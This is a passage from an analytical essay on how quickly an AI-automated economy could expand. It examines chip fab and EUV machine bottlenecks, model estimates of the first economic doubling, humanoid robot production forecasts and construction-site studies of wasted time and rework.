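Coleman, an engineer who develops AI models for a Samsung fab in the United States, makes a more detailed case for pessimism in *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*. Coleman supposes that AI could do all digital office work at ten times human speed, and expects that leading-edge chip capacity would then grow by 17 to 18% a year over the next two to three years, rather than 14%. Coleman expects capable humanoid robots to add little. At 18% a year, capacity would double in about four years.

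Coleman's reasons are mostly physical. A wafer can take months to pass through a fab's thousands of steps. Engineers have to run real wafers, study the defects and adjust the process, which takes one to two years at the leading edge. An EUV machine takes four to five months to assemble, or seven to nine including installation. Better planning might cut only three to six months from a fab's construction. Robots would not help much, because fabs already run automatically except for maintenance and repair.

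These are good reasons to expect each fab to remain slow to build, but weaker reasons to think the number of fabs must grow slowly, because many fabs can adjust their processes in parallel. Two to three years is also about how long a fab takes to build, so the forecast mainly describes the start of an expansion. Coleman calls the estimate "ultimately a guess". The essay also relies on an AI model for many of its sources. It gives ASML's output as about 65 EUV machines a quarter in one place and 65 a year in another; the yearly figure is roughly right.

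Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats slow fabs as a reason for a gradual start. It describes three ways AI could help produce better AI, each with its own delay. Better software takes effect after about three months, the time needed to train a new model. Better chip designs take many months, because existing fabs have to adopt them and then make a stock of new chips. Producing more chips takes years, because it requires new fabs. In one scenario, AI progress needs all three and begins at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024, but eventually speeds up until the doubling time is months or less.

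The economy could double every several months even if fabs take three years to build, provided fabs are a small enough share of capital. It could not double every month with that build time, because it would have to grow about 69 billion-fold while a single fab was being built. Forethought expects the delays to shorten as technology improves, and its fastest growth rates depend on that. The fab delay would probably slow the growth of computing more than that of industry as a whole, because fabs are a larger share of the capital that computing needs.

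### What starting early requires

Builders can start slow plants early only if they know how many they will need. Forecasting errors matter more as growth speeds up. If an economy doubles every 12 months but builders plan for 13, they will have 15% too few fabs after three years. If it doubles every 6 months and they plan for 7, they will have 45% too few.

ASML's plans show how hard it is to expand production of EUV machines quickly. In late 2022 it planned to be able to make 90 a year by 2025 or 2026 (Evertiq, *ASLM plans to adjust capacity to meet future demand*). Its target for 2026 was at least 60, already 36% more than in 2025 (Jacobs, 2026, *ASML plans to build at least 60 EUV machines this year*). By October 2026 ASML was saying it would not be able to meet demand in 2027 or 2028.

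On the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis blamed part of the shortage on suppliers' doubts about demand. AI companies know how much computing they want, but each supplier further up the chain expects somewhat less demand and builds accordingly. Suppliers have been through booms and busts and do not want to pay for idle factories. Firm orders reduce this problem. Some of ASML's customers already want to order machines for 2029 and 2030, and the company now asks for sizeable down payments, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026).

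The suppliers also have to be able to expand. An EUV machine contains about 18 special mirrors, a light source that fires lasers at droplets of molten tin, and stages that move with nanometre accuracy. Dylan Patel estimates that the German optics company Zeiss has fewer than a thousand people working on its part of the machine. In March, Patel thought even a very aggressive expansion would raise ASML's output to only a little over 100 machines a year by 2030. By October, ASML was planning for 110 a year by 2028 and considering about a dozen more. Its chief executive said that Zeiss and the other suppliers were not limiting its output.

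Patel's forecast was therefore too low, and strong demand does seem to increase supply. But the increase is slow compared with the growth rates in question. *ASML will be unable to meet AI-driven customer demand in 2027, 2028* (Sterling and Vifflin, 2026) reports that capacity will rise by 30% in both 2027 and 2028. At that rate it doubles in 2.6 years.

Starting fabs early does not help if they all need a machine that the growing economy cannot make. If the supply of EUV machines grew by 30% a year whatever anyone paid, and every unit of output needed the same amount of EUV capacity, the economy could grow by only 30% a year in the long run, and extra fabs would stand empty. The bottleneck argument is right in this case, but the limit comes from the supply of machines and would be the same even if fabs took a week to build.

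An automated industrial base that included ASML and its suppliers could build more factories like theirs, so EUV machines would not be outside its control. Two of the obstacles that Patel describes, scarce specialists and doubts about future demand, would also be much smaller in an economy that had automated all work and was visibly doubling.

A single country might be in a worse position. ASML sells no EUV machines to China, for example. Patel expects China to have working machines of its own by 2030 but not to produce many. ASML took five to seven years to get from working EUV machines to mass production in fabs. An economy that doubled every year would grow at least 32-fold in that time if nothing else held it back.

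### Ways around a slow plant

The podcast's host suggested going back to older fabs, which can make chips without EUV machines. Nvidia's A100, a chip from that generation, does about a third as many calculations per second as a recent one in the same number format. Patel replied that the practical difference is much larger, because AI models run on many chips at once and data moves far more slowly between chips than within them. In one comparison of two newer Nvidia chips running the same models, the better chip was about 20 times as fast.

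That comparison does not measure the penalty for using older fabs, because both of the newer chips come from the same generation of manufacturing. Most of the difference comes from design and networking, and Patel agrees that some of those improvements would carry over to a new chip made in an older fab. The penalty is probably more than threefold but otherwise very uncertain. In Part 1's model, growth stayed fast even when computing and robot bodies both cost ten times as much, so switching to much worse chips would be expensive but would not stop growth.

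The equipment for older chips is also more plentiful. In the third quarter of 2026 ASML sold 17 EUV machines and 104 of older types, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Japanese companies make some of it too, and Patel is confident that China will be able to make its own by 2030.

Running existing fabs for longer hours would add at most 11%, because EUV machines already work about 90% of the time. Making the machines faster is more promising. Tom's Hardware reports strong demand for upgrades to machines already in use, and ASML is working to raise the power of its light source from 500 to 1,000 watts. Such upgrades could postpone a shortage by about one doubling, but each provides only a one-time gain.

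Better chip designs might further delay the point when fab construction limits growth, because the same factories could then supply more computing. Forethought estimates that chips could improve about a hundredfold with the current approach to making them, which would allow six or seven doublings of computing without increasing wafer production. Some of these gains would take longer because they depend on better lithography machines, and Forethought agreed with a reader that these machines often require new fabs.

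### What would show that the workarounds fail

Today's chip shortage does not show that the slowest plants would set the pace for an automated industrial base, because it arose in an industry that still depends on scarce specialists and whose companies did not expect so much demand. Some shortage is likely in the first years of any rapid expansion. Thubron, in *TSMC CEO says it will be "a long time"*, reports that the shortage now extends to equipment, power and packaging as well as to the fabs of TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker. That makes it harder to solve by expanding any one supplier, but it does not rule out expanding them all together.

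Coleman proposes a useful test. If AI helped ASML raise output from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years, Coleman would conclude that the obstacles were mainly organisational. Output would then be doubling about every 15 months, close to Part 1's estimate for the whole economy. If AI could do the specialists' work, buyers had paid in advance, and output still grew by only 30% a year, the bottleneck argument would be much stronger. It would be stronger still if new chips from older fabs, designed for current AI models, turned out to be tens of times worse than leading-edge ones.

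Buyers could pay far more for EUV machines if that produced more of them. Patel calculates that making the chips for a one-gigawatt data centre in a year takes about three and a half EUV machines. Together, those machines cost $1.2 billion, while the data centre costs about $50 billion. Even if the machines' price tripled and the first data centre bore the whole increase, the data centre would cost only about 5% more. Patel says that ASML has never raised its prices by more than the improvement in its machines, so nobody yet knows how much output would rise if prices were much higher.

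## Why the first doubling takes longer

The doubling times so far apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries and always has new plants about to open. Today's economy has neither. Machinery makes up about 1% of American output, compared with 17% in the fastest-growing mix, and there are almost no capable robots. The first plants of an expansion also produce nothing until construction ends.

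Suppose an economy has 100 units of capital. Ten of them make capital goods and can produce their own replacement in a year, while the other 90 make consumer goods. Assume that nothing wears out, plants open instantly and all new capital goes into making more capital goods. The capital-goods sector then doubles every eight months, but the economy's total capital takes 29 months to double because the sector has to grow from 10 units to 110. The second doubling of the total takes 12 months and the third takes 10.

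### A small automated sector in a large economy

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* begins with a similar case. Investors put a share i of GDP each year into a fully automated sector, which also reinvests everything it makes. The sector's capital K grows according to

dK/dt = gK + iY,

where g is the maximum growth rate and Y is today's GDP, which stays constant. Total output has doubled when the automated sector produces as much as the old economy. If a dollar of yearly output takes c dollars of capital, this happens after

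t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gc/i) years.

About 13% of American GDP now goes into structures, equipment and housing, and Part 2 treats that as a rough upper limit on i. The economy doubles in about five years if i is 13%, and in about twelve if i is 0.1%. The lower investment adds only seven or eight years because each halving of i delays the economy's doubling by one doubling time of the automated sector, or about 14 months.

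These results fit a g of about 0.6 a year and a c of about 3. With those values and 0.1% of GDP, the automated sector would add only 2% to total output after six years, despite growing extremely fast throughout. Once it had doubled the economy, the next doubling would take less than two years.

The twelve-year wait depends heavily on the growth rate, and would be 16 years if g were 0.45. The formula also assumes that a dollar diverted from today's economy buys a dollar's worth of whatever the new sector needs. That is reasonable for 0.1% of GDP but optimistic for 13%, since firms that build houses cannot readily supply machine tools. However, 0.1% of American GDP is about $30 billion a year, which would pay for two leading chip fabs at most, so a sector that started this small would have to buy chips and many other goods from outside for years.

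One assumption makes the estimated wait too long. In the formula, $3 of automated capital produces $1 of output a year, as in today's economy, but capital that grows at a rate of 0.6 a year must produce at least $1.80 of new capital a year for every $3. Correcting this would shorten the wait by about a year.

### Industry by industry

Part 2 models 71 American industries separately to see how much the shortage of machinery and metals matters. A planner decides at every moment how much each industry produces and how much new capacity it gets. No industry can produce more than its plants allow. New investment can use only what remains after industries have supplied one another, replaced worn-out capital and met consumers' needs. Production methods, net exports and the consumption of every good stay as they are today. The planner chooses the feasible path that ends with the most output in the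 fastest-growing mix.

The model assumes a planner who knows the future and never builds the wrong plant. Its transition is therefore the fastest possible with these methods, and real investors would take longer.

In the model, machinery and metals double within months, and construction takes somewhat longer. Of the industries that growth depends on, utilities are the slowest, because they are already a large part of the economy and power stations need a lot of capital. Every industry needs energy, so Part 2 uses the output of utilities as its best single measure of the economy's size. These are the times to reach each multiple of today's utility output, before construction lags:

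| Utility output | Free labour, current utilisation | With robots and computing, current utilisation | With robots and computing, emergency utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.1 years | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 5.8 years | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.2 years | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

With emergency utilisation, the third doubling takes about 13 months, close to the 12 months of steady growth in the same model.

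Longer running hours help the first doubling more than later ones. They cut the first doubling time by 44%, from 4.3 years to 2.4, but shorten the steady doubling time by only a quarter. At the start, growth is limited by the existing capacity to make capital goods, and extra shifts increase that capacity without any construction. Binder expects investors to bid up the prices of machinery and construction work, which would bring idle factories back into use and might draw more people into factory jobs while the boom lasted.

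### Waiting for the first plants

When Part 2 adds construction lags, it assumes that no plants are under construction at the start. The next table combines these lags with limits on the reinvestment share, which here means the share of GDP that goes into adding new capital and replacing worn-out capital. Each cell gives the time for the first doubling of utility output, followed by the extra time for the second. All times assume emergency utilisation.

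| Reinvestment share | No lag | Six-month lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effective limit | 2.4, then 1.4 years | 4.1, then 1.9 years | 5.6, then 2.2 years |
| At most 50% | 2.6, then 1.9 years | 4.3, then 2.3 years | 5.8, then 2.6 years |
| At most 30% | 3.8, then 2.8 years | 5.3, then 3.2 years | 6.7, then over 3.3 years |

A one-year lag adds more than three years to the first doubling, but the lag equation implies it would add only about seven months to each doubling in steady growth. The first doubling is probably delayed more because the economy has to build in stages. It needs more machine shops before it can make enough equipment for new power stations, and each stage has to wait for the previous stage's plants to open.

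Binder summarises the results as electricity doubling in about four years and again in another two. That matches the six-month column, in which plants run around the clock and builders work about as fast as they now do in China. If structures had the 14-month lag of large American projects and equipment had a three-month lag, the average lag would be eight or nine months. Interpolating in the table then gives a first doubling of about five years.

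Saving more than about 70% of output brings no further gain, because the economy can't yet make enough capital goods to use the extra savings. This also makes the assumption of fixed consumption less important. In the version without lags, that assumption means reinvesting about 60% of output by the second year and nearly 90% by the fourth, which Part 2 acknowledges no real economy would do. But capping reinvestment at 50% delays the first doubling by only a few months.

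Other omissions could matter more. Investors might hesitate, and the first automated construction crews would still be learning, both of which could lengthen the first doubling. But the economy will probably have partly shifted towards automation and capital goods before AI can do all the work, which could shorten it. Assuming fixed net exports also rules out importing machine tools, an option open to a single country but not to the world as a whole.

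### How soon the first robots could arrive

The transition also depends on first making enough robots. Epoch AI supposes that robots suddenly become capable of most manual work at the end of 2027, and asks how many the world could be making three years later. It starts with earlier surges in demand, comparing how fast annual output grew before and after each one.

| Product | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
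| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
| American and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 |

Epoch AI infers from the most comparable cases that a shock multiplies these yearly factors by 1.4 to 2.2. This range excludes rubber, where the multiplier was more than 4, and drones, where it was 1.2. If the world were making 200,000 humanoid robots a year when the shock came, the same acceleration would raise output to between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

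Accounting for factory construction and parts supply lowers the estimates. Building factories would take much of the first year, leaving about two years of rapid production. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. In Epoch AI's estimate, a typical humanoid needs six planetary reducers, one of the main types, and the world makes about 3 million of these a year. Even if robot makers bought them all, they could build only 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the 2025 output.

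Reducers are much easier to make than advanced chips because they need accuracy only to micrometres, not nanometres, and don't require clean rooms. Epoch AI thinks that, with enough demand, reducer output could grow 10 to 30 times by 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Robots with very dexterous hands might need three times as many reducers each. Overall, Epoch AI considers 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible, but thinks more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

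Going from 200,000 robots a year to 5 or 10 million in three years means doubling production every six to eight months. Industry as a whole could not double that fast with present methods, but robot makers could draw on a much larger economy. At $30,000 each, 10 million robots would cost $300 billion, or about 1% of American GDP.

Epoch AI's estimate assumes that people run the expansion and mostly leaves out robots building robots. This probably makes little difference at first, because rich countries could find enough workers without robots. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with about 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Robot labour would matter more once the expansion needed tens of millions of workers, and by then the estimate would probably be too low.

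Part 2 checks its model, which has 20 million robots by about the fourth year, against Epoch AI's work. The two fit reasonably well. If output rose steadily to 5 or 10 million robots a year over three years and kept growing at the same pace for a fourth, roughly 14 to 28 million would be built in total. But this tests only the start of the model, and Epoch AI's figures are for the whole world, while Part 2 models the United States.

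### Converting plants that already exist

Converting a car factory avoids most of the wait for a new building. Tesla did this at its Fremont, California, plant in 2026. The last Model S and Model X cars left the line in early May (财联社, a Chinese financial news service, *马斯克发布大合照*, 2026), and Tesla cleared the old equipment in 46 days (Teslarati, *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*). By 21 October the company had announced that the new line was making its Optimus humanoid robots (ETV Bharat, *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week*, 2026). The changeover therefore took less than six months, slightly faster than the 6 to 10 months Epoch AI gives for American car plants.

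A factory can take a long time to reach full output after production starts. Tesla has space to build a million Optimus robots a year at Fremont, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, aims for 20,000 a week by the end of 2027. He warned that output would rise slowly at first because the product is new. At 20,000 a week, the plant would need about twice as many planetary reducers as the world now makes, if each Optimus used as many as the robot in Epoch AI's estimate. Even a factory that is converted quickly may therefore have to wait for its suppliers.

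*how quickly could robots scale up*, a set of rough calculations, suggests that converted car factories might produce a billion robots a year in under five years. In the discussion, a reader reaches the same number by assuming that output grows tenfold every year from 10,000, but none of the wartime industries in Epoch AI's comparison managed even fivefold growth in a year. The original estimate compares robots with cars by weight, and readers point out that a robot has far more motors and joints for its weight. The same source also mentions a suggestion that the batteries alone might need ten times today's lithium production. Car factories probably have enough floor space for a very large number of robots, but the supply of gears and batteries would run out much sooner.

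Conversion also does little to speed up the first doubling for the economy as a whole. Part 2 lets its planner dismantle any of the roughly $50 trillion of existing buildings and equipment and reuse the parts. Even with unrealistically little waste, this brings the first doubling of utility output forward by at most a few months. Most of that capital already produces things people need, and much of the rest is housing.

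### Telling a slow start from slow growth

One slow doubling isn't enough to tell whether growth is steady or accelerating. Suppose electricity output takes four years to double after full automation arrives. Output growing steadily at 19% a year would also double in four years, and the next doubling would take another four. In Part 2, the next doubling takes about two years.

A fast first doubling would also be ambiguous evidence of how fast later doublings could be. Davidson and Hadshar expect a tenfold gain in output from AI-directed human workers. Even a fifth of that would double output, largely through better use of existing plants, but the next doubling would still require new plants.

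Machinery and metals would give an earlier indication, since Part 2 projects that they will double within months, or somewhat later with construction lags. If machines could do all the work, owners were reinvesting half of output, and machine-tool production still took four years to double, the model would be wrong about how fast industry can reproduce itself. Robot output is a less useful sign because, although production of humanoids already doubles about every six months, the base is only about 16,000 a year, and Epoch AI finds that most buyers want them for research or marketing.

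## Waiting, rework and idle time in construction

Construction lags slow every doubling of an industrial base, so it matters how much of a typical build is avoidable waiting. Horman and Kenley (2005), in *Quantifying Levels of Wasted Time in Construction with Meta-Analysis*, pooled about 30 years of studies and found that 49.6% of construction time went to wasteful activity, though the amount varied widely.

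The 49.6% is a share of working hours, so it doesn't mean that builders could finish plants in half the time. A project can waste many hours without finishing any later. A site with twenty crews might have ten of them waiting at any moment and still make progress all day. A build takes longer when there is non-value-adding time in the schedule, when nobody does anything that brings the plant nearer completion.

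### What counts as waste

Researchers usually divide working hours into three kinds. Direct work, or value-adding time, is spent putting the plant together, for example by welding a pipe into place. Supporting work, such as carrying the pipe to the welder and measuring where it goes, adds nothing to the plant itself but is necessary with present methods. Waste is the rest, such as time spent waiting for the pipe or looking for it.

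The standard way to measure these shares is work sampling. An observer walks round the site at random times and notes what each worker is doing. If 29 of every 100 observations show direct work, workers probably spend about 29% of their hours on it. In a time study, the observer instead follows one crew or task continuously and times each step, which gives more detail about fewer people.

Salling, Pérez and Wandahl (2022), in *Breakdown Work Sampling*, sampled the work of 22 carpenters renovating flats in Denmark. Over nine days they made 2,100 observations, enough to measure the share of direct work to within two percentage points. The carpenters spent 29% of their time on direct work, 29% on preparation, 17% on carrying things, 13% on talking, 10% on walking and 3% on waiting.

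The estimate of how much time these carpenters wasted depends far more on the definition of waste than on sampling error. Waste was 13% of their time if it includes only walking and waiting, and 71% if it includes everything except direct work. Measuring with a ruler took up 10% of their time, and some researchers count it as direct work, which would raise the direct share from 29% to 39%.

### How much of the working day is direct work

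*What a Waste of Time* (Wandahl, Neve and Lerche, 2021) is the largest collection of studies of how construction workers spend their time. It covers 474 cases from the 1970s onwards, 300 of them from North America. Direct work averaged 43.6% of working time, but individual cases ranged from under 10% to over 90%. Wandahl and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between trades or countries, and they attribute much of the spread to inconsistent definitions.

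The 43.6% average for direct work is hard to reconcile with Horman and Kenley's 49.6% average for waste, if "waste" is taken literally. Together they leave only about 7% of time for all the carrying, measuring and planning on a site, and the Danish carpenters spent 59% of their time on such things. The samples differ, but a more likely explanation is that, as Salling and colleagues say, studies before 1985 usually had just two categories, direct work and everything else. Horman and Kenley's waste figure therefore probably includes a lot of necessary work.

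Kalsaas, in *Work-Time Waste in Construction*, suspected that some published figures were exaggerated for political purposes. One method in that study classified only 5% of working time as waste, while a closer look at a smaller amount of work gave 17%. These are single cases and may be unusually good ones, but they make it risky to assume that building sites always waste half of working time.

The most relevant evidence for an industrial base comes from large industrial projects such as petrochemical plants and power stations. *Examining the impact of Advanced Work Packaging and WorkFace planning* (2025) uses work sampling from 84 of them. With ordinary planning, direct work averaged 35% of hours and delays 40% in one set of projects, compared with 46% and 32% in the other. Delays include waiting, travel across the site and unscheduled breaks.

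A high share of direct work doesn't guarantee high output, since a welder can weld slowly all day. *Work Sampling Can Predict Unit Rate Productivity* (Liou and Borcherding, 1986) used 45 data points from 15 power-plant projects and concluded that the shares do predict how many hours a unit of work takes. Other researchers doubt that this holds in general, because categories differ so much between studies.

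### What rework costs

Work sampling easily misses rework because redoing a job can look like direct work to someone walking past. Researchers look for it in cost records instead. The Construction Industry Institute, a research body at the University of Texas, defines field rework in *An Investigation of Field Rework in Industrial Construction* (2001) as anything that crews have to do more than once on site, along with the removal of work already installed. A contractor charges the hours and materials for rework to a separate account and compares the total with the contract's value.

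Most estimates of rework costs are a few per cent of project cost. Love and Sohal's *Capturing rework costs in projects* (2003) found 3.15% and 2.4% of contract value in two Australian projects. The Construction Industry Institute's *The Field Rework Index* (2001) gives an average of just over 3% of construction-phase cost for heavy industrial projects. *Measuring the Impact of Rework on Construction Cost Performance* (2009), which draws on 359 projects in the institute's database, reports that direct costs are often about 5%.

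Love's most recent figure is much lower. *How much does field rework in construction actually cost* (2026), a summary from the American Society of Civil Engineers, reports that one contractor's quality managers went through its actual costs and found that rework before completion averaged 0.38% of contract value. The worst project reached 3.67%. The managers thought repairs after completion cost about as much again, which would bring the average to 0.76%. They also found that the company's projects had heavily underreported these costs, so the total may still omit some rework.

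At the high end, ENR's *Contractors Confront the Growing Costs of Rework* gives an institute's estimate of 12.4% for civil and heavy industrial projects. ASCE explains that estimates this high combine quality problems with change orders, which are formal instructions to alter a project. Better workmanship would not prevent the expense of a client deciding halfway through to move a wall. For mistakes alone, a few per cent of cost seems a reasonable central estimate.

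### How work comes to a stop

A construction task can start properly only when everything it needs is in place. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (2026) draws on a survey in which workers at American nuclear construction sites attributed their unproductive hours to materials, tools, clashes with other crews, overcrowding, time spent on instructions and late inspections.

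Suppose the drawing for a set of pipe supports arrives a week late. The pipefitters are already on site, so they start on another area or put up the pipes they can. Lauri Koskela, a construction researcher, calls this improvisation "making-do" and counts it as a separate type of waste. When the drawing comes, the crew has to move its tools back and find the right materials again. By then the crane may be busy elsewhere, and the insulation crew that was due next has arrived and has nothing to insulate.

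Much of this happens at the start of the day. The Danish carpenters spent 13% of their first hour on direct work, compared with 42% in the hour before noon. *Daily huddles' effect on crew productivity* (Wandahl, Pérez and colleagues, 2023) reports that four carpenters at another Danish site spent only 8% of the first two hours of each day on direct work. Their most common activity was talking about how to do the job. The site manager spent about 70% of those two hours on past or future work, such as claims and purchasing, and 12.5% on that day's production.

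Small failures add up when trades depend on one another. The Last Planner System, a method of weekly planning, tracks these failures with percent plan complete, the share of tasks promised for the week that foremen finish as promised. Mastt's *Last Planner System*, a vendor's guide, reports that only 54% of planned weekly work gets done. This is a weak source, but the figure is useful for illustration. If a task needs three other crews to finish first, and each keeps its promise 54% of the time, all three will be ready on time in only 16% of weeks. That rises to 51% of weeks at 80% reliability and 73% at 90%. These calculations assume that the crews' failures are unrelated, but a storm or a missing shipment can delay them all at once.

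People respond to unreliable handovers by padding their estimates. A foreman who expects a job to take eight days promises it in twelve, and the next trade books its crew for day thirteen. If the job finishes on day eight, the site sits idle for four days before that crew starts. If it finishes on day fourteen, the crew has to wait despite the padding. Because the next trade is held up by late finishes but doesn't start sooner after early ones, the schedule grows even when the padding was generous on average.

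Errors take longer to correct the later they are found. A misplaced anchor bolt takes minutes to fix before the concrete is poured. If nobody notices it until the machine arrives, the crew has to break up finished concrete while everyone who needs the machine waits. The Construction Industry Institute argues that field rework mostly begins in design and project definition, long before crews reach the site. Albarrami, Bosché and Smith (2026), in *The need to better manage information in field rework*, interviewed eight experienced practitioners, who said that the damage depends on how many other activities rely on the faulty work and how quickly reliable information and approvals arrive. Eight interviews are too few to measure these effects, but the reasoning is sound, and neither factor appears in a rework cost account.

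Inspections delay work in a similar way. A plasterer can't close a wall until an inspector has approved the wiring inside it. The inspection may take an hour, but if the inspector comes twice a week, the average wait is two days.

### A schedule with five tasks

Whether any of this moves the opening date depends on the critical path, the chain of dependent tasks whose total length fixes the earliest finish. Here is a small invented project in which workers waste half of all hours on site:

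| Task | Can start after | Weeks | Hours on site | Wasted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations | Groundbreaking | 8 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Steel frame | Foundations | 10 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Pipes and cables | Steel frame | 12 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Making and delivering the main machine | Order, placed at groundbreaking | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Installation and testing | Pipes and cables; delivery of the machine | 6 | 4,000 | 2,000 |

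Pipes and cables are ready after 30 weeks, but the machine arrives after 40. Installation and testing take another six, so the plant opens after 46 weeks. The machine's delivery is on the critical path, and the other site work could finish up to ten weeks later without delaying the opening.

Now suppose better management halves the wasted hours, cutting total hours from 40,000 to 30,000. With the same crews, the three building tasks take a quarter less time, and pipes and cables are ready after 22.5 weeks. Testing still takes six weeks because the length of the test runs doesn't depend on how busy the crew is. The machine still arrives in week 40, so the plant still opens in week 46.

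Ordering the machine 20 weeks before groundbreaking would save no labour, but the plant would open in week 36, because the critical path would now run through the foundations, the frame and the pipes. Halving the wasted hours would then bring the opening forward by 7.5 weeks, to week 28.5. The same improvement on site can therefore save no time or nearly two months, depending on what else holds up the project.

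The cost of rework is an equally poor guide to how long it delays a plant's opening. Suppose the crew on a $20 million project has to redo $600,000 worth of pipes, or 3% of the project's cost. If this takes two weeks, the project still has eight weeks to spare and opens on time. But suppose the machine arrives with its bolt holes in the wrong places and needs an adapter plate that takes three weeks to make. The plate costs only $20,000, or 0.1% of the project's cost, but it delays the opening by three weeks.

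The share of calendar time spent waiting is a separate measure from the share of hours wasted on site. If the machine spends 25 of its 40 weeks in the supplier's queue, nobody is working on the critical task for 25 of the 46 weeks, or 54% of the schedule. This is close to the 50% of hours wasted on site only by coincidence, and neither share can be used to estimate the other.

Researchers sometimes conflate unproductive hours with delay. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* divides the blame for delays from low productivity using the same equations it uses for extra cost. This in effect assumes that an unproductive hour delays the plant equally wherever it occurs. *Work Sampling Programs* (1980), which compares eight sampling programmes on power-plant and industrial sites, includes a concept closer to what a scheduler needs, in which the sampling targets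 activities on the critical path.

Wasted labour hours slow industrial growth by making plants more expensive, which lengthens the payback time, P. Labour makes up 40 to 60% of installation costs on a typical industrial project, so cutting labour hours by a quarter would save about 10 to 15% of those costs. Waiting on the critical path also slows growth, but by lengthening the construction lag, L.

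Saving hours on work that doesn't determine the opening date can even make the lag slightly longer. In the five-task project, pipes and cables wait an average of 22 weeks between installation and opening. If the crews work faster but start as early as before, that wait rises to 28 weeks, because the machine still arrives in week 40. The project manager can avoid this by using the time saved to start the site work later.

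### Whether better planning shortens builds

Planning can clearly reduce wasted hours. WorkFace Planning, a method that Canadian builders developed in the early 2000s, gives a crew a job only when its drawings, materials, tools and access are ready. Advanced Work Packaging starts earlier and arranges design and purchasing in the order in which crews will build. The averages in *Examining the impact of Advanced Work Packaging and WorkFace planning* are as follows, with supporting work as the remainder:

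| Data from | Planning method | Direct work | Supporting work | Delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity consultant, 61 projects | Ordinary | 35% | 25% | 40% |
| | WorkFace Planning only | 40% | 24% | 36% |
| | Both methods | 43% | 23% | 34% |
| Engineering firm, 23 projects | Ordinary | 46% | 21% | 32% |
| | WorkFace Planning only | 53% | 20% | 27% |

If a plant needs a fixed amount of direct work, raising the share of labour hours spent on it from 35% to 43% cuts total hours by about 18%. The gain may not all come from planning, since the companies chose which projects to plan this way and the comparison does not adjust for size, location or industry. The engineering firm's ordinary projects also had a higher share of direct work than the consultant's best-planned ones, so differences between firms, or between their observers, seem to matter at least as much as the planning method.

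Even with both methods, delays took up a third of all hours, so planning alone probably could not come close to eliminating waste, at least with human crews and managers.

*Activity Analysis for Direct-Work Rate Improvement in Construction* (2011) reports that repeatedly sampling a site and fixing the worst obstacles raised direct work significantly, based on 26 data points from two large construction firms. In the Last Planner System, foremen promise only tasks that are ready to start. Ballard (2000), in *The last planner system of production control*, presents the system as an alternative to project controls that only detect deviations afterwards. *Last Planner Control System Applied to a Chemical Plant Construction* reports that identifying obstacles in advance raised the share of planned tasks that crews completed at the plant.

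An earlier project introduced the system to all ten of its subcontractors in November 1994. *Improving Work Flow Reliability on Projects* reports that one contractor finished with a labour performance factor of 1.32, where lower is better. The contractor guessed that it would have finished at around 2.5 if it had not changed how it managed production.

There is much less evidence on completion dates than on hours and completed tasks. The closest thing to a trial is a 2007 comparison of two similar refinery upgrades in Alberta. The project that used parts of both packaging methods installed 50% more pipe per labour hour and finished on time. However, the planned date may not have been early, and two projects are too few to separate the effect of planning from that of a better crew or an easier site.

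There is also some evidence that starting construction before the design is complete causes delays. Laufer and Cohenca found in 1990 that projects with only 20% of the design complete when construction began were likely to face considerable delays. Their labour hours also deviated from the plan by up to five times as much as those of projects that began with 90% complete. An industry that built the same plant many times would start each copy with nearly all the drawings finished, so it should avoid many of these problems without any new planning method.

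### Waiting that is worth keeping

Better coordination could remove most of the time crews spend finding out what to do, looking for tools or waiting for a drawing that someone could have finished earlier. It could also prevent rework caused by contradictory drawings and shorten the wait for approvals. This waiting does nothing to protect the project and is largely an information problem, so AI that tracked every part and drawing could plausibly help well before robots did the building.

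Some idle time protects a project against bad ground conditions, failed deliveries and faults found in testing. A stock of spare pipe or a week of slack looks like waste until one of these problems occurs. In *Extending the Last Planner System® to the Entire Project*, Ballard, Vaagen and colleagues (2020) name overly deterministic planning as one of three main weaknesses in current project planning. Inspections also protect the project. A builder can arrange for the inspector to come sooner, but skipping the inspection only delays the discovery of any errors.

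Builders can often get the same protection against delay with less spare time. Suppose five tasks follow one another, each takes ten days on average, and their durations vary independently with a standard deviation of three days. To be 90% sure of finishing each task within its allotted time, a planner has to add about 3.8 days to each, or 19 days in all. A single reserve of about nine days at the end gives the same 90% confidence in the finish date, because early and late tasks partly cancel out.

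The shared reserve works only if each crew is standing by to start as soon as the previous one finishes, whether early or late. Keeping human workers on standby is expensive, which is one reason builders book crews for fixed dates and accept the gaps between tasks. Standby would be much cheaper with robots if their labour costs as little as *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimates. It would then make sense to keep spare robots waiting beside every critical task, and the fastest automated sites might waste a larger share of their labour hours than today's sites do.

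## How far a single build can be shortened, and what that gains

### Parallel builds and faster builds

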